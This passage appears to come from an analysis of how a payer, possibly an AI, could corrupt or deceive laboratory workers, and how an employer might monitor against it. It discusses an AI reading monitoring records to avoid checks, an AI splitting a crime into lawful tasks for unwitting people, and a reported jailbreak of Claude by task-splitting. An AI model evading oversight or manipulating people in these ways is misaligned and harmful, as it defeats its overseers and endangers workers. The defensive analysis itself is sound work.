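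This advantage would disappear if the AI could read the employer's monitoring records. In the original example, software runs most of the laboratory's equipment. If that software also stored the schedule of checks or the list of open investigations, an AI that controlled it would no longer have to guess. The employer should keep those records on a separate system that the laboratory's AI can't reach.

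Defenders could also use AI to read every flag, compare a worker's explanation with her other records, and predict how a payer would respond to a new rule before the employer adopted it. Even simple screening can help against careless opponents. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven basic rules for spotting abusive listings flagged 52 of the 303, with only one false alarm. However, they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the result probably overstates how well the rules would work on new ones, and they expect a sophisticated poster to find ways around them.

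A defender may not gain much by constantly adjusting its audits. Das and colleagues compare an auditor who fixes the chance of each audit in advance with one who adjusts it after seeing everyone's reports. They find no advantage to adjusting under their assumptions, one of which is that the population is so large that no single person can change the overall pattern. That may fit a bank or a benefits agency better than a group of 50 workers, where one unusual case stands out. A good random schedule, kept secret, is still a sensible place for a small employer to start.

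### Getting the cabinet opened without a bribe

Better monitoring of payments may lead a payer to use something other than money. A favour, such as a job for the technician's brother, might never appear in her accounts. Threats can also replace money, as some of the earlier cases showed.

If 80 of every 100 attempts on the cabinet involve a bribe and monitoring catches 30% of bribes, it stops 24 of the 100 attempts. If payers then switch to other methods and use bribes in only 40 of every 100 attempts, monitoring stops 12, although it still catches 30% of bribes.

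Switching from payments to threats or favours can also make the payer's task harder. A worker who receives a threat has a reason to ask the security office for help, and a favour usually takes longer to arrange than a transfer. If these alternatives were as easy and reliable as money, payers would presumably use them already. So the monitoring could still prevent some attempts, although they wouldn't appear in its statistics.

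Deception is harder to deal with. The payer could persuade the technician that she was doing something legitimate, such as letting in a repair crew. The deterrence formula would then not apply, because she wouldn't know she was doing anything wrong. Help Net Security reports Krook's warning that an AI could divide a crime into small lawful jobs for different people, none of whom would know the purpose. He considered 20 combinations of people and circumstances and found that existing criminal law would clearly hold someone liable in only one. In ten others, liability would depend on what the person knew or intended, and in the remaining nine no one would be liable.

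Hackers have already used the same trick on an AI. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's Claude to help with cyberattacks by posing as a security company and splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks. People can also fall for such requests, particularly if each one resembles their normal work.

One advantage for the employer is that a deceived worker, unlike a bribed one, has nothing to hide. If a supervisor asked her the next morning whether anyone had made an unusual request, she would probably mention the repair crew, and the employer could check whether it had sent one.
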